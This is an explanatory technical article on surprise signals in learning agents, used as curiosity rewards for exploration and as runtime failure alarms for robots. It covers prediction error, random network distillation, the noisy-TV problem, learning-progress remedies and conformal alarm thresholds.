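# Surprise as Curiosity Reward and as Danger Warning in One AI Agent

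## What a surprise signal measures and the two jobs it is given

A learning agent is a program that improves its behaviour through experience. Many such agents also have a model that predicts what they will observe next. A surprise signal is a number that is high when the agent's observation differs from the model's prediction, or when the model is unsure. The most common kind measures how wrong each prediction was.

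Two lines of research give opposite answers to whether an agent should approach or back away from something it failed to predict. Exploration researchers add the surprise signal to the agent's reward, so that the agent seeks out what it cannot yet predict. Safety researchers treat a high surprise value as a sign that the agent has left the conditions it can handle, and have it slow down, stop or hand control to a person.

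Most of this work is in reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard set-up. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected total of future rewards, usually with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) gives a small example in which one action leads to a particular state with probability 0.7 and earns 5 points, while another action, taken from a different state, leads there with probability 0.3 and loses a point.

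The agent has to learn these numbers by trying actions, and it will choose badly if it has seen only a small part of its environment. The simplest remedy is to act at random some of the time. Amin and colleagues point out that this is slow in large environments and can mean repeating unsafe actions, which is a concern in robotics. Surprise signals offer a more directed way to explore. They usually require a world model, which Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined as a module that learns to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions.

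### Prediction error and its four sources

Prediction error is the distance between a prediction and the outcome. If a robot's model predicts that a ball will roll 2 metres and the ball rolls 2.5, the error is 0.5 metres. When the observation is a camera image, the model predicts a long list of numbers, and the error is typically the squared distance between the predicted list and the observed one. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) uses a variant. Its robot vehicle has a world model that estimates the hidden state of the surroundings before and after each observation, and the surprise signal is the divergence between the two estimates.

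A large error alone does not show what caused it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list four possible causes in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. The examples in the table involve a hypothetical household robot.

| Source of error | Example | Does more data of the same kind remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | The robot has met only one dog | Yes |
| Randomness in the world | Someone tosses a coin | No |
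| Inadequate model | The robot has no sensor for wet floors, so its skids look arbitrary | No. It needs another sensor, or a model able to represent the pattern |
| Imperfect training | A better setting of the network exists, but the training procedure missed it | Not reliably |

Prediction error is useful as a reward for exploration only when it comes from the first source, because that is the only case in which the agent reliably learns something from a visit. Burda and colleagues note that in practice the error mixes all four sources. An agent rewarded for raw error can end up watching television static, which never becomes predictable (the "noisy-TV" problem). The mixing is less of a problem for a warning system, because a robot that skids for reasons its model cannot represent has grounds for caution whether or not more practice would help. But the right response may differ by source,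 and the developer cannot identify the source from the error alone.

### Ignorance and noise

Much of the later research depends on separating the first two sources, ignorance and noise. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from chance in the world and remains however much data is collected. A gambler with a new coin does not know its bias, and each toss is also random. A thousand tosses would give a good estimate of the bias but would not make the next toss any less random.

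The usual tool for separating ignorance from noise is an ensemble, which is several models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings. Each model outputs a mean (its best guess) and a variance (how much scatter it predicts around that guess). The models tend to agree where data is plentiful but may disagree where it is scarce, so the spread of their guesses estimates ignorance. The variance that each model predicts estimates noise.

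Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, make this exact with the law of total variance. They apply it to a network with a probability distribution over its weights. For an ensemble that gives every model equal say, it becomes:

*total variance = mean of the models' variances (noise) + variance of the models' means (ignorance)*

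Suppose one model predicts a mean of 2 and another predicts a mean of 4, each with a variance of 1. The noise is the mean of the variances, which is 1. The ignorance is the variance of the means. Each mean is 1 away from their average of 3, so the ignorance is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. The total of noise and ignorance is 2.

Now suppose that both models predict 3 and each expects a variance of 2. The total is still 2, but all of it is noise, and an agent that investigated would learn nothing. An agent that saw only the total would treat the two cases alike.

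The same thing happens when models choose between categories. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating uncertainty, compares two ensembles. In the first, every member spreads its probability evenly over the answers. In the second, each member puts all its probability on one answer, but the members split evenly between the answers. Both ensembles give the same averaged prediction, but the uncertainty comes from noise in the first and from ignorance in the second.

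Depeweg and colleagues tested whether the separation makes a practical difference, first on 750 artificial data points that were crowded in three clusters and sparse between them, with noise that varied from place to place. Their ignorance estimate was high where data was scarce, but total uncertainty did not distinguish those regions. They then had a learner choose its own training examples over 150 rounds, either by ignorance or by total uncertainty. On a simulated system with complicated randomness, choosing by ignorance gave a log-likelihood of 1.18 on held-out data, against 0.57 for total uncertainty (higher is better). On a problem where ignorance and total uncertainty rose together, the scores were almost equal, at −2.04 and −2.06. So the gain depends on noise being uneven across the environment, as it often is outside the laboratory.

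Another advantage of ensemble disagreement over prediction error is that a planner can compute it for an action the agent has not yet taken, whereas prediction error can be computed only after the outcome is known. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) use disagreement to score imagined sequences of actions before a simulated robot carries any of them out. This is a considerable benefit for safety, because the warning can come before the agent takes a dangerous action.

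Ignorance and noise are harder to separate in a trained network than in theory. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cautions that the two often can't be cleanly separated and that their meanings change with context. The other two sources of error also fit this split badly. Models that all lack a needed input can agree on a wrong answer, so the ensemble's measured ignorance is low. They can also treat the effect of the missing input as noise, although one more sensor would remove it. Low disagreement is evidence that the models have learned the same thing, which is usually but not always correct.

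### One signal, two formulas

The exploration use fits in one line:

*reward for learning = task reward + weight × surprise*

The surprise term is a bonus if its weight is positive, which teaches the agent to go where surprise is high, and a penalty if its weight is negative, which teaches the agent to stay away. *DREAMer-VXS* uses a bonus, and the weight sets how much curiosity counts relative to the task. Such a bonus should fade as the agent explores, because the world model trains on whatever the agent visits and its errors there shrink.

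Researchers actively use this method. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tests 24 rewards that need no external task in one common agent design. Curiosity rewards, which are for prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress, performed best overall, although the best single reward varied with the experiment. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, plain prediction error did very well, while many rewards from other families did not help. Before any training aimed at the game's score, the best agent there reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game's own rewards.

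The safety use is a comparison:

*alarm = 1 if surprise > threshold, otherwise 0*

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to robots that have learned tasks by imitating people, with a threshold calibrated on successful runs. Its surprise signal is random network distillation, which measures a trained network's error in copying a fixed random one. Burda and colleagues introduced this signal as an exploration bonus, but Römer and colleagues treat a high value as a warning of failure rather than a reason to explore. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), another failure detector for robots, uses the prediction error itself as one of the scores it compares with a threshold.

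A bonus or penalty changes the policy gradually, through learning over many attempts, and doesn't affect what the agent does on any single occasion. An alarm interrupts the policy immediately without changing it.

### Where the two uses came from

Schmidhuber described the exploration use at the start of the 1990s. He proposed rewarding the controller (the part of the system that selects actions) whenever the world model's predictions were wrong. As the model improved, the reward would disappear and the controller would move on, which he called boredom. He also saw a weakness in this design: in a partly random world, the controller will fixate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. His revised proposal rewarded improvement in the model's predictions instead of its errors. In a test world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and others fixed, the revised reward reduced the model's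 error on the fixed reactions up to ten times faster than random search did.

The curiosity reward was not designed to account for danger. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005) looks back on Schmidhuber's work, which assumed from the outset that building a world model is good, and explicitly sets aside the worry that "curiosity may kill the cat". His scheme treated pain, such as that from a robot bumping into a wall, as a negative external reward, separate from the curiosity term.

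The warning use is about as old. It grew out of novelty detection, which tries to recognise inputs unlike those a network has trained on. Pomerleau (1992), in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, proposed using the extent of novelty to judge whether a network suits its current task. He trained a small neural network both to steer a road vehicle and to reconstruct the camera image from the network's own compressed internal version. The reconstruction was good on familiar roads but poor on a fork or a two-lane street, which the training had not included.

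The error in the copy correlated with the steering error at 0.92 over a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane and widened to two. Pomerleau therefore let the vehicle drive faster when the copy was accurate and slower when it was not. He attributed the success partly to the network's small size and narrow training, so the correlation does not indicate what larger systems would achieve. *InDRiVE* (2025) has since applied the exploration approach to driving, treating surprise as a reward instead of a warning. Its driving agent earns reward for reaching situations where an ensemble of predictors disagrees.

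In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues later made these concerns part of a general research agenda, with safe exploration as one of its problems. They argued that exploration is dangerous because the agent takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well, and that common methods that assume the best about unexplored options make no attempt to avoid disaster. More sophisticated methods could be worse than random ones, they added, since consistently following a bad plan may do more damage than making scattered bad moves. Their example was a person who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

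*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats changes in conditions after training as a separate problem. Systems in this situation lack the skill of recognising their own ignorance. For example, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and is often highly confident in its mistakes.

### Harm is a third quantity

Whether it is used as a curiosity reward or a danger warning, a surprise signal measures unfamiliarity, randomness or a mix of the two, not how harmful an outcome would be. A robot may predict very accurately that driving off a ledge will break it, so its surprise at the fall would be close to zero. A harmless new painting on the wall may produce high surprise in the same robot.

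Experiments show the same mismatch. Burda and colleagues plotted the exploration bonus as their agent played *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps. The bonus spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, but also when it picked up a useful object. In work on failure warnings, Römer and colleagues note that unfamiliar observations don't always lead to failure, because a robot can often cope with a scene it has never met. Their system therefore raises an alarm only if the robot's choice of actions is also highly uncertain.

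The link between surprise and harm therefore depends on circumstances. In a video game or a padded laboratory, most unfamiliar things are safe, and a bonus for surprise does little harm. Near a cliff or a power line, unfamiliar things deserve more caution. Information about which case applies has to come from outside the surprise signal. In the method of Vlastelica and colleagues, the designer supplies it by specifying a set of states that the robot must not enter, and the planner estimates the probability that a sequence of actions ends up there. Ignorance and noise both affect that estimate, but they do not affect which states belong to the set.

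## Rewarding surprise without rewarding noise

Raw prediction error is a poor curiosity reward near noise because it stays high however long the model trains. Researchers have tried to fix this by changing what the model predicts or how its error is turned into a reward.

### From pixels to learned features

The simplest curiosity reward is the squared prediction error of a forward model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action:

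*reward = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²*

This works badly with camera images, because small, irrelevant details can dominate the error. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the agent keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it. For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments. They compared several versions of the reward on nine games, and predicting raw pixels did poorly on all nine.

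Pathak and colleagues therefore have the model predict a short description of the image, its features, instead of the image itself. Ideally the features would cover whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect it, such as a car with another driver, but leave out the leaves. Their method learns such features as follows:

1. An encoder turns each image into a list of 288 numbers, which are its features.
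2. An inverse model looks at the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Its mistakes train the encoder.
3. A forward model predicts the next features from the current features and the action.
4. The agent's reward is the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones, times a constant.

The inverse model keeps the leaves out of the encoder's output. Their movement gives no clue about whether the agent turned left or right, so encoding it doesn't help the model.

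Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a 3-D maze of nine rooms, where the only task reward was for finding a vest. When they started 350 steps from the vest, agents without curiosity never found it, and neither did agents that predicted pixels. The feature-based agent achieved a perfect score in two of its three runs (66%). In another test, the agents started 270 steps away and white noise covered 40% of the image. The feature-based agent still scored perfectly, while the pixel-based agent, which had managed the task without noise, did much worse. The agent's actions had no effect on the noise in this test, a condition that later experiments show is important.

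### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) does without predictions of the future. It uses two networks, each of which turns an observation into a list of numbers. The target network has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary, but the same image always produces the same output. The predictor network trains to reproduce the target's output on the images the agent has seen. The reward is the predictor's squared error:

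*reward = ‖predictor's output − target's output‖²*

Suppose the target turns a picture of a new room into the numbers (0.8, −0.3), while the predictor gives (0.2, 0.5). The differences are 0.6 and 0.8, so the reward is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After many visits, the predictor gives (0.7, −0.2) for the same picture, and the reward is only 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A room that looks very different still gives a large reward, because the predictor has not been trained on anything like it.

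In their paper on RND, Burda and colleagues checked this behaviour on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and varied the number of examples of the other digit. The more examples there were, the smaller the error on new images of that digit, so the error works like a rough count of how often the agent has seen something similar. In this experiment, ordinary training did not teach the predictor to copy the target on every image, including unfamiliar ones. A predictor that learned to do so would make the reward vanish too early.

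RND removes two of the four sources of prediction error described earlier. Randomness in the world no longer makes the correct prediction uncertain, because the target's output depends only on the agent's current image. The developer can also avoid the error of an inadequate model by giving the predictor a design that can represent the target. The remaining error comes mostly from lack of data, with some from imperfect training.

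### Combining curiosity with a task

The size of RND's prediction error varies between games and shrinks during training, so a weight that balances curiosity against the game's own score in one game may be wrong in another. Burda and colleagues therefore divide the curiosity reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its long-run totals.

The images need similar treatment. The target network's weights never change, so it cannot adapt to dim or low-contrast images as an ordinary network can. Its outputs might then barely differ from one image to the next, and the error would carry little information. To prevent this, Burda and colleagues subtract a running average from each pixel, divide by the pixel's standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. The starting averages come from a randomly acting agent that plays briefly before training.

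They also keep separate value estimates for the two rewards. A value estimate is a prediction of the total future reward from the current state, and the agent's learning algorithm uses it to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The RND agent has one estimate for the game score and another for curiosity, and adds them together:

*total value = value of future score + value of future curiosity*

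The curiosity total and the score total should end at different times. Burda and colleagues describe a player attempting a difficult move to reach what may be a secret room. If a game over ended all future curiosity reward, the player would be too cautious to try. The real penalty for failure is having to replay the familiar opening, so the curiosity total should continue into the next game. The score total should stop at game over, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy early reward, lose on purpose, and repeat the cycle forever.

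Separate estimates also let the developer discount the two rewards differently. The agent did better when it discounted future points less than future curiosity rewards (discount factors of 0.999 and 0.99 per step). But when both totals ended at game over, a single estimate did slightly better than two, so the separation brought no benefit by itself.

Burda and colleagues make this argument for simulated environments, where the agent can always start again. It doesn't apply to a physical robot, which may not survive its first failure.

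### What RND achieved in 2018

*Montezuma's Revenge* was the standard hard test for exploration, because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even when the agent plays perfectly. Burda and colleagues trained most of their agents on about 1.97 billion frames, using 128 copies of the game in parallel. The RND agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a curiosity reward and 4,753 for the average human. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level and occasionally completed the level. Agents trained on the curiosity reward alone consistently found more than half of the rooms, and in one run they found 21.

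These scores are now dated, and even at the time RND did not help in every game. It helped in *Venture*, averaging 1,859 points while the algorithm without curiosity scored zero. But it made little difference in *Solaris*, and in *Pitfall!* neither agent found any positive reward.

RND also did not produce long-range planning. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent has to save two keys for the last two doors, although using them earlier earns points immediately. The curiosity reward for saving them was too small to outweigh those points, and agents rarely found the right strategy by chance.

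### The noisy-TV problem

The noisy-TV problem began as a thought experiment, but it also arises in environments with no television. Burda and colleagues compared an RND agent with an otherwise identical one whose network had to predict features of the next observation. The second agent averaged only 400 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so near a doorway the model could not predict whether one more step would take the agent into the next room. Each crossing therefore produced a large prediction error that training could not remove.

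In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a nine-room maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

Pathak and colleagues' features did not prevent this. They leave out changes unrelated to the agent's actions, but here the agent causes the change. A new picture on the screen is good evidence that the agent has pressed the button, so it helps the inverse model infer the action, and the encoder keeps it. The forward model still cannot predict which picture will appear. An agent that controls a source of randomness can therefore keep rewarding itself without learning anything.

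RND works with some televisions but not others. Suppose the set has five channels, each showing a still picture, and the button selects one at random. A forward model cannot reliably predict which picture comes next, so its error persists. RND's reward depends only on how familiar the current picture is, so it fades as the agent becomes familiar with all five.

RND solves the problem of unpredictable outcomes, but it can still reward the agent for looking at endlessly new images, such as static on a screen. If the static has 200 dots, each black or white, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns, and the agent will practically never see the same one twice. The predictor may in time learn to handle static in general, but until then the agent gets a reward for every new pattern.

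Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, measured the effect in a maze of four rooms, with the start and goal in opposite corners. In one of the other rooms, an extra coordinate took a new random value at every step. They compared RND with a goal-based method, which moves towards states whose learned descriptions resemble the goal's. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, their descriptions gradually become less like the goal's.

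The RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room, and continued to do so after finding the goal. It also visited 91% of the possible combinations of place and random value, compared with 36% for the goal-based agent. This is largely because it spent more time in the noisy room, where an agent keeps seeing new values whether or not it moves.

The effect on the task was smaller. RND's success rate fell by about 11%, from 90%, and the goal-based method's fell by about 8%, from 98%. The RND agent also earned a reward for reaching the goal, which probably limited the damage. Bastankhah and colleagues then replaced the random coordinate with one that the agent could control but that was irrelevant to the task. RND still explored more of the space than the goal-based method did, 65% compared with 40%. So some of RND's wasted effort comes from pursuing novelty of any kind,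 not noise in particular.

### Remedies for noise

**Learning progress.** The simplest version of Schmidhuber's reward for improvement is the agent's prediction error before a training update minus the error after it. This should be close to zero for static, because training does not help the agent predict it. But the difference from a single update is small and erratic.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, try to make the comparison steadier with a method they call learning progress monitoring. One network predicts the next observation. Another, the error model, predicts how large the error of the previous version of that network would have been in the same situation. The reward is:

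*reward = expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version*

If the mean squared error is 0.8 for the old version of the model and 0.4 for the new one, the reward is log 0.8 − log 0.4, or about 0.69. If both versions have an error of 0.25 on a screen of static, the reward is zero. Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing, and that it is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. They assume in the proof that the noise follows a simple bell curve. They also show that a comparison based on one sample can be negative even when the model has learned something, which is why the method uses an expected error for the old version.

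Another approach is to estimate how much of the error is noise and reward the agent only for the rest. An older method, the Aleatoric Mapping Agent, has the forward model predict its own variance and subtracts that from the error.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, arrive at a similar reward by a different route. They want to pay the agent for reducing the model's error on everything it has seen so far, not only on the latest event. Calculating this directly would mean running the model on the agent's whole history at every step, but the sum simplifies. Suppose the error on one event is 10 when the agent first sees it, and later falls to 7, then 4, then 3. The improvements are 3, 3 and 1, which add up to 7. That is just the first error minus the last, because everything in between cancels out. So the reward for an event can be:

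*reward = current error − error that will remain after training*

The cancellation is exact if later improvements count as much as immediate ones. The remaining error isn't known in advance, so a separate network, the critic, learns to estimate it from the errors measured just after each update. Bhaskara and Wang point out that both of Schmidhuber's rewards are special cases. Setting the remaining error to zero gives the raw prediction error, and setting it to the error after one update gives the simplest form of learning progress.

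The critic's task is easier than the world model's, because the critic only needs to learn how hard an event is to predict, not what will happen. It also tends to correct itself, because if it underestimates the noise somewhere, the reward there stays high and the agent returns, which gives the critic more data about that place.

A reward for disagreement among an ensemble of models disappears on static once the models have seen enough examples, because they all come to predict the same uniform grey. Until then, the models may still disagree. Training several models also takes more compute than training one.

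**Information gain** rewards the agent according to how far an observation changes its beliefs. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulate agents that estimate the probability of each outcome from counts. For a coin toss, such an agent starts by giving heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. If the first toss is heads, its estimate for heads rises to 0.75. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, one more head raises the estimate only from 0.5 to about 0.505. This toss is as surprising as the first, because heads again had a probability of 0.5, but the agent learns almost nothing from it.

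Gruaz and colleagues found that, across many simulated environments, information gain was usually the best reward for discovering every state and for building an accurate model. Novelty, a reward for reaching rarely visited states, was best for spreading visits evenly. A mixture of the two came close to the best result on all three measures.

Those environments had a limited number of separate states. Hou and colleagues note that calculating information gain for images usually requires a probability distribution over the model's settings, which takes a lot of computation. Measuring the change in the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of its surroundings, as *DREAMer-VXS* does, takes less. Static then earns no reward as long as the hidden state leaves it out. But if the model records each pattern of static as part of the state, every new pattern changes the agent's beliefs, and the agent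 is again rewarded for static.

**Temporal representations.** Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, propose C-TeC, a method that learns to match each state and action with later states in the same run by placing the descriptions of matching pairs close together and those of other pairs far apart. The reward is the distance between the description of the current state and action and that of a state the agent reaches later, so it is high where the future is hard to predict. Static that changes at every moment does not help match a present to its future, so training does not favor descriptions that include it.

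### How well the remedies work

Hou and colleagues tested several of these rewards on a simulated car that has to explore different positions and speeds. In the noisy version, they added a control that froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the average share of possible states each agent visited over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
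| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced exploration least with learning progress monitoring, but without noise this method explored less than disagreement. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results there had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points. The clearest result is that performance with inverse-model features collapsed. These features had coped perfectly with static that the agent could not influence, but here the agent could switch the noise on, as it could with the television in the maze.

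In a test on digit images, one image always led to itself, while another led to a random digit. Learning progress monitoring stopped rewarding either one after about 150 training steps. The method that subtracts predicted variance took about 400, and in the meantime its rewards for the two differed, which would have drawn an agent towards the random one for a while.

Hou and colleagues also used a 3-D maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall displayed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Learning progress monitoring visited the most places in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. In the maze without noise, a method that rewards distance from states already visited did best, with 1,276 places. The case for learning progress is therefore strongest when the developer expects noise.

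Bhaskara and Wang used a simpler environment, a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white dots. In the other half, the pattern is random on every visit. They let each agent take 35,000 steps, then measured how well its world model predicted the learnable half. The results are averages over five runs, and lower scores mean better predictions.

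| How the agent explored | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| RND, using the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Random movement | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND, using the dot patterns | 6.84 |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every dot would have an error of about 7.07, so the agent with the raw-error reward learned almost nothing about the learnable half. It spent almost all its time among the random cells. The two RND agents differed only in their input. The one that received positions soon ran out of new ones, while the one that received dot patterns kept getting new patterns. RND can therefore work well near noise if the developer knows which inputs are noise-free, but this is rarely possible with a camera.

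Curiosity-Critic came close to matching the version that was given the true noise level from the start. Its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the correct value after 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, it spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 53% for RND with positions and 43% for random movement.

Random movement beat four of the curiosity rewards, including one-step learning progress. The grid has no walls, so an agent that moves at random easily reaches the learnable half, which it would not do in a maze. Bhaskara and Wang left ensemble disagreement out of the comparison because it needs several world models, and they have not yet tested their method in large environments.

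There is less evidence on how temporal representations handle noise. Mohamed and colleagues ran C-TeC in a 256-by-256 grid with a noisy region, and the agent covered every state. They report no results for other methods in that test, so RND or random movement might have done the same. C-TeC explored more than RND in their noise-free tests on simulated robots and in the game Craftax.

No experiment compares all these remedies on the same task. Across the experiments, raw prediction error and inverse-model features fail when the agent can produce noise at will, and rewards based on what the model can still learn work better.

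### Evidence from people

Hou and colleagues took their idea from a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people monitor their own learning progress as they explore. If that is how curiosity generally works, people should lose interest in pure noise. But in the experiments that Gruaz and colleagues review, learning progress described people's choices well in some cases, while novelty, surprise or information gain did so in others. Gruaz and colleagues suggest that these differences may depend on each experiment's environment, since different signals work best in different environments. People who followed surprise alone would be vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem, just as artificial agents are.

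Human curiosity can also override caution. Gruaz and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults accepted the risk of an electric shock to find out how a magic trick worked.

### Randomness that can hurt

The remedies treat noise as anything the agent cannot learn to predict, and that can still include dangerous events. Suppose a robot crosses a wet floor and slips at random on one step in ten. It learns from the first few slips, so the curiosity reward is high. After a thousand steps, its models agree on the risk, further slips barely change its beliefs, and learning progress is close to zero. The reward has disappeared, as it should, but the robot is as likely to fall as before. A developer who used the same signal as a danger warning would get no alarm on that floor.

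Inverse-model features can miss other hazards. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues warn that such features may leave out important parts of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect. Pathak and colleagues wanted their features to include a car driven by someone else, but that car may reveal nothing about the agent's last action. If the encoder leaves the car out, an unexpected swerve will not register as surprise.

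C-TeC carries the opposite risk. It ignores static because static doesn't affect what happens later, but a robot's slip does. Mohamed and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, their reward rises when an action leads to widely scattered future states that the agent has visited before. A robot could therefore earn extra reward for stepping onto a floor that sends it sliding in unpredictable directions across a familiar room.

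A developer who removes noise from the curiosity reward needs to keep a separate estimate of that noise for safety. Curiosity-Critic already produces one, since its critic learns how unpredictable each situation will remain. But the critic's estimate would be at least as high for a screen of static as for a wet floor, so it would still need outside information about harm.

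## Using surprise as a warning

A surprise alarm runs alongside a robot's policy and compares a signal with a threshold at every step. A developer builds one as follows:

1. Choose a surprise signal.
2. Record it on runs in which the robot works normally.
3. Set a threshold that normal runs rarely exceed.
4. Decide what the robot should do when the signal exceeds the threshold.

None of these steps requires examples of failure. This suits robots that learn by imitating people, because their training data consists almost entirely of successes.

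### Choosing the signal

If the agent has a world model, the obvious warning signal is the model's prediction error. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach (2025) keep it running in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*. At each step, the model predicts the next 16 steps. Once those have passed, the signal is the average absolute difference between the predictions and what happened. The policy learned from the same data as the model, so they assume that the policy is in an unfamiliar situation whenever the model predicts badly.

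The researchers tried this on a simulated figure that had learned to walk. When they raised gravity by 50%, the figure kept falling over, and the error rose with each fall. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. The error peaked at the blow and returned to its earlier level once the quadcopter had steadied itself. These were demonstrations, so they give no detection rates.

A world model can also estimate how wrong it is likely to be. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a model on normal runs to output a standard deviation with each prediction, and used the average standard deviation as the warning signal. This worked better than using the same model's prediction error. Their explanation is that a model can still predict a single outcome correctly by luck when its inputs are unfamiliar.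 A single model's predicted standard deviation estimates noise in the data rather than the model's lack of knowledge. Training doesn't guarantee that it will rise on unfamiliar inputs, though it usually did in their tests.

RND needs no world model. Römer and colleagues train its predictor network on successful runs only, so the error stays low in familiar scenes. They apply it to the policy's internal description of the camera image, which worked much better than the raw image, probably because the description leaves out details that don't matter for the task. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine signals and found that the best two were RND and a network that estimates how likely an observation would be in a successful run. They left out ensemble disagreement because running several networks takes a lot of computation and RND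 had performed better in earlier work.

A simple signal may be enough. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the average of a run's observations and a measure of their similarity to the training data. It matched or beat heavier detectors on standard reinforcement learning tests, with about 600 times less computation.

A single high value is weak evidence, whichever signal is used. Römer and colleagues add up the values over a window of recent steps, because judging each step separately flagged most of the successful runs. Adding up all the values since the start of the run raises the alarm late, because the total mainly reflects how long the run has lasted.

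### Setting the threshold

The simplest threshold is a percentile of the signal on normal runs. If the developer chooses the 99th percentile, 1% of normal steps will exceed it. Because a run has many steps, false alarms can still be common. If the steps were independent, a normal run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

It is therefore better to limit false alarms per run. Conformal prediction does this by ranking. The developer records the highest value of the signal in each of a set of successful runs, sorts these peaks from lowest to highest, and uses one of them as the threshold:

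*rank of the threshold = (number of runs + 1) × (1 − accepted false-alarm rate), rounded up*

With 50 runs and an accepted false-alarm rate of 10%, this gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th-lowest peak. The peak of a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions among the others. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 runs.

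The calculation assumes nothing about the shape of the signal's distribution or how well the signal predicts failure. A signal unrelated to failure would get the same guarantee, because the guarantee covers false alarms and not missed failures.

A fixed threshold can fail when some stages of a task are naturally harder to predict. Domberg and Schildbach simulated an arm that picks up a ball and holds it in place. The prediction error peaked at about 1.5 during the normal pick-up, then fell to 0.4. When they tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint to imitate a defect, the error rose to about 1.0. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the defect would also have given a false alarm during the pick-up.

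Xu and colleagues use a threshold that changes during a run. They average the signal at each moment across some successful runs, then use the largest deviations in other successful runs to set a margin above that average. Such a threshold works best when runs keep a similar pace. Römer and colleagues found that these thresholds gave more false alarms when a robot did parts of its task in a different order or at a different speed.

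The conformal guarantee holds only while conditions stay the same, which seriously limits an alarm meant to detect change. In tests on real robots, Xu and colleagues started one task with a crumpled towel and another with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set from runs in familiar conditions, most signals flagged most runs, including successful ones. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs for every new setting.

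Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, report progress on this problem by training a small detector on the internal activity of a policy that takes camera images and written instructions. Unlike the alarms described so far, the detector learns from labelled failures. On tasks it had not seen, its limits on false alarms and missed failures held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods.

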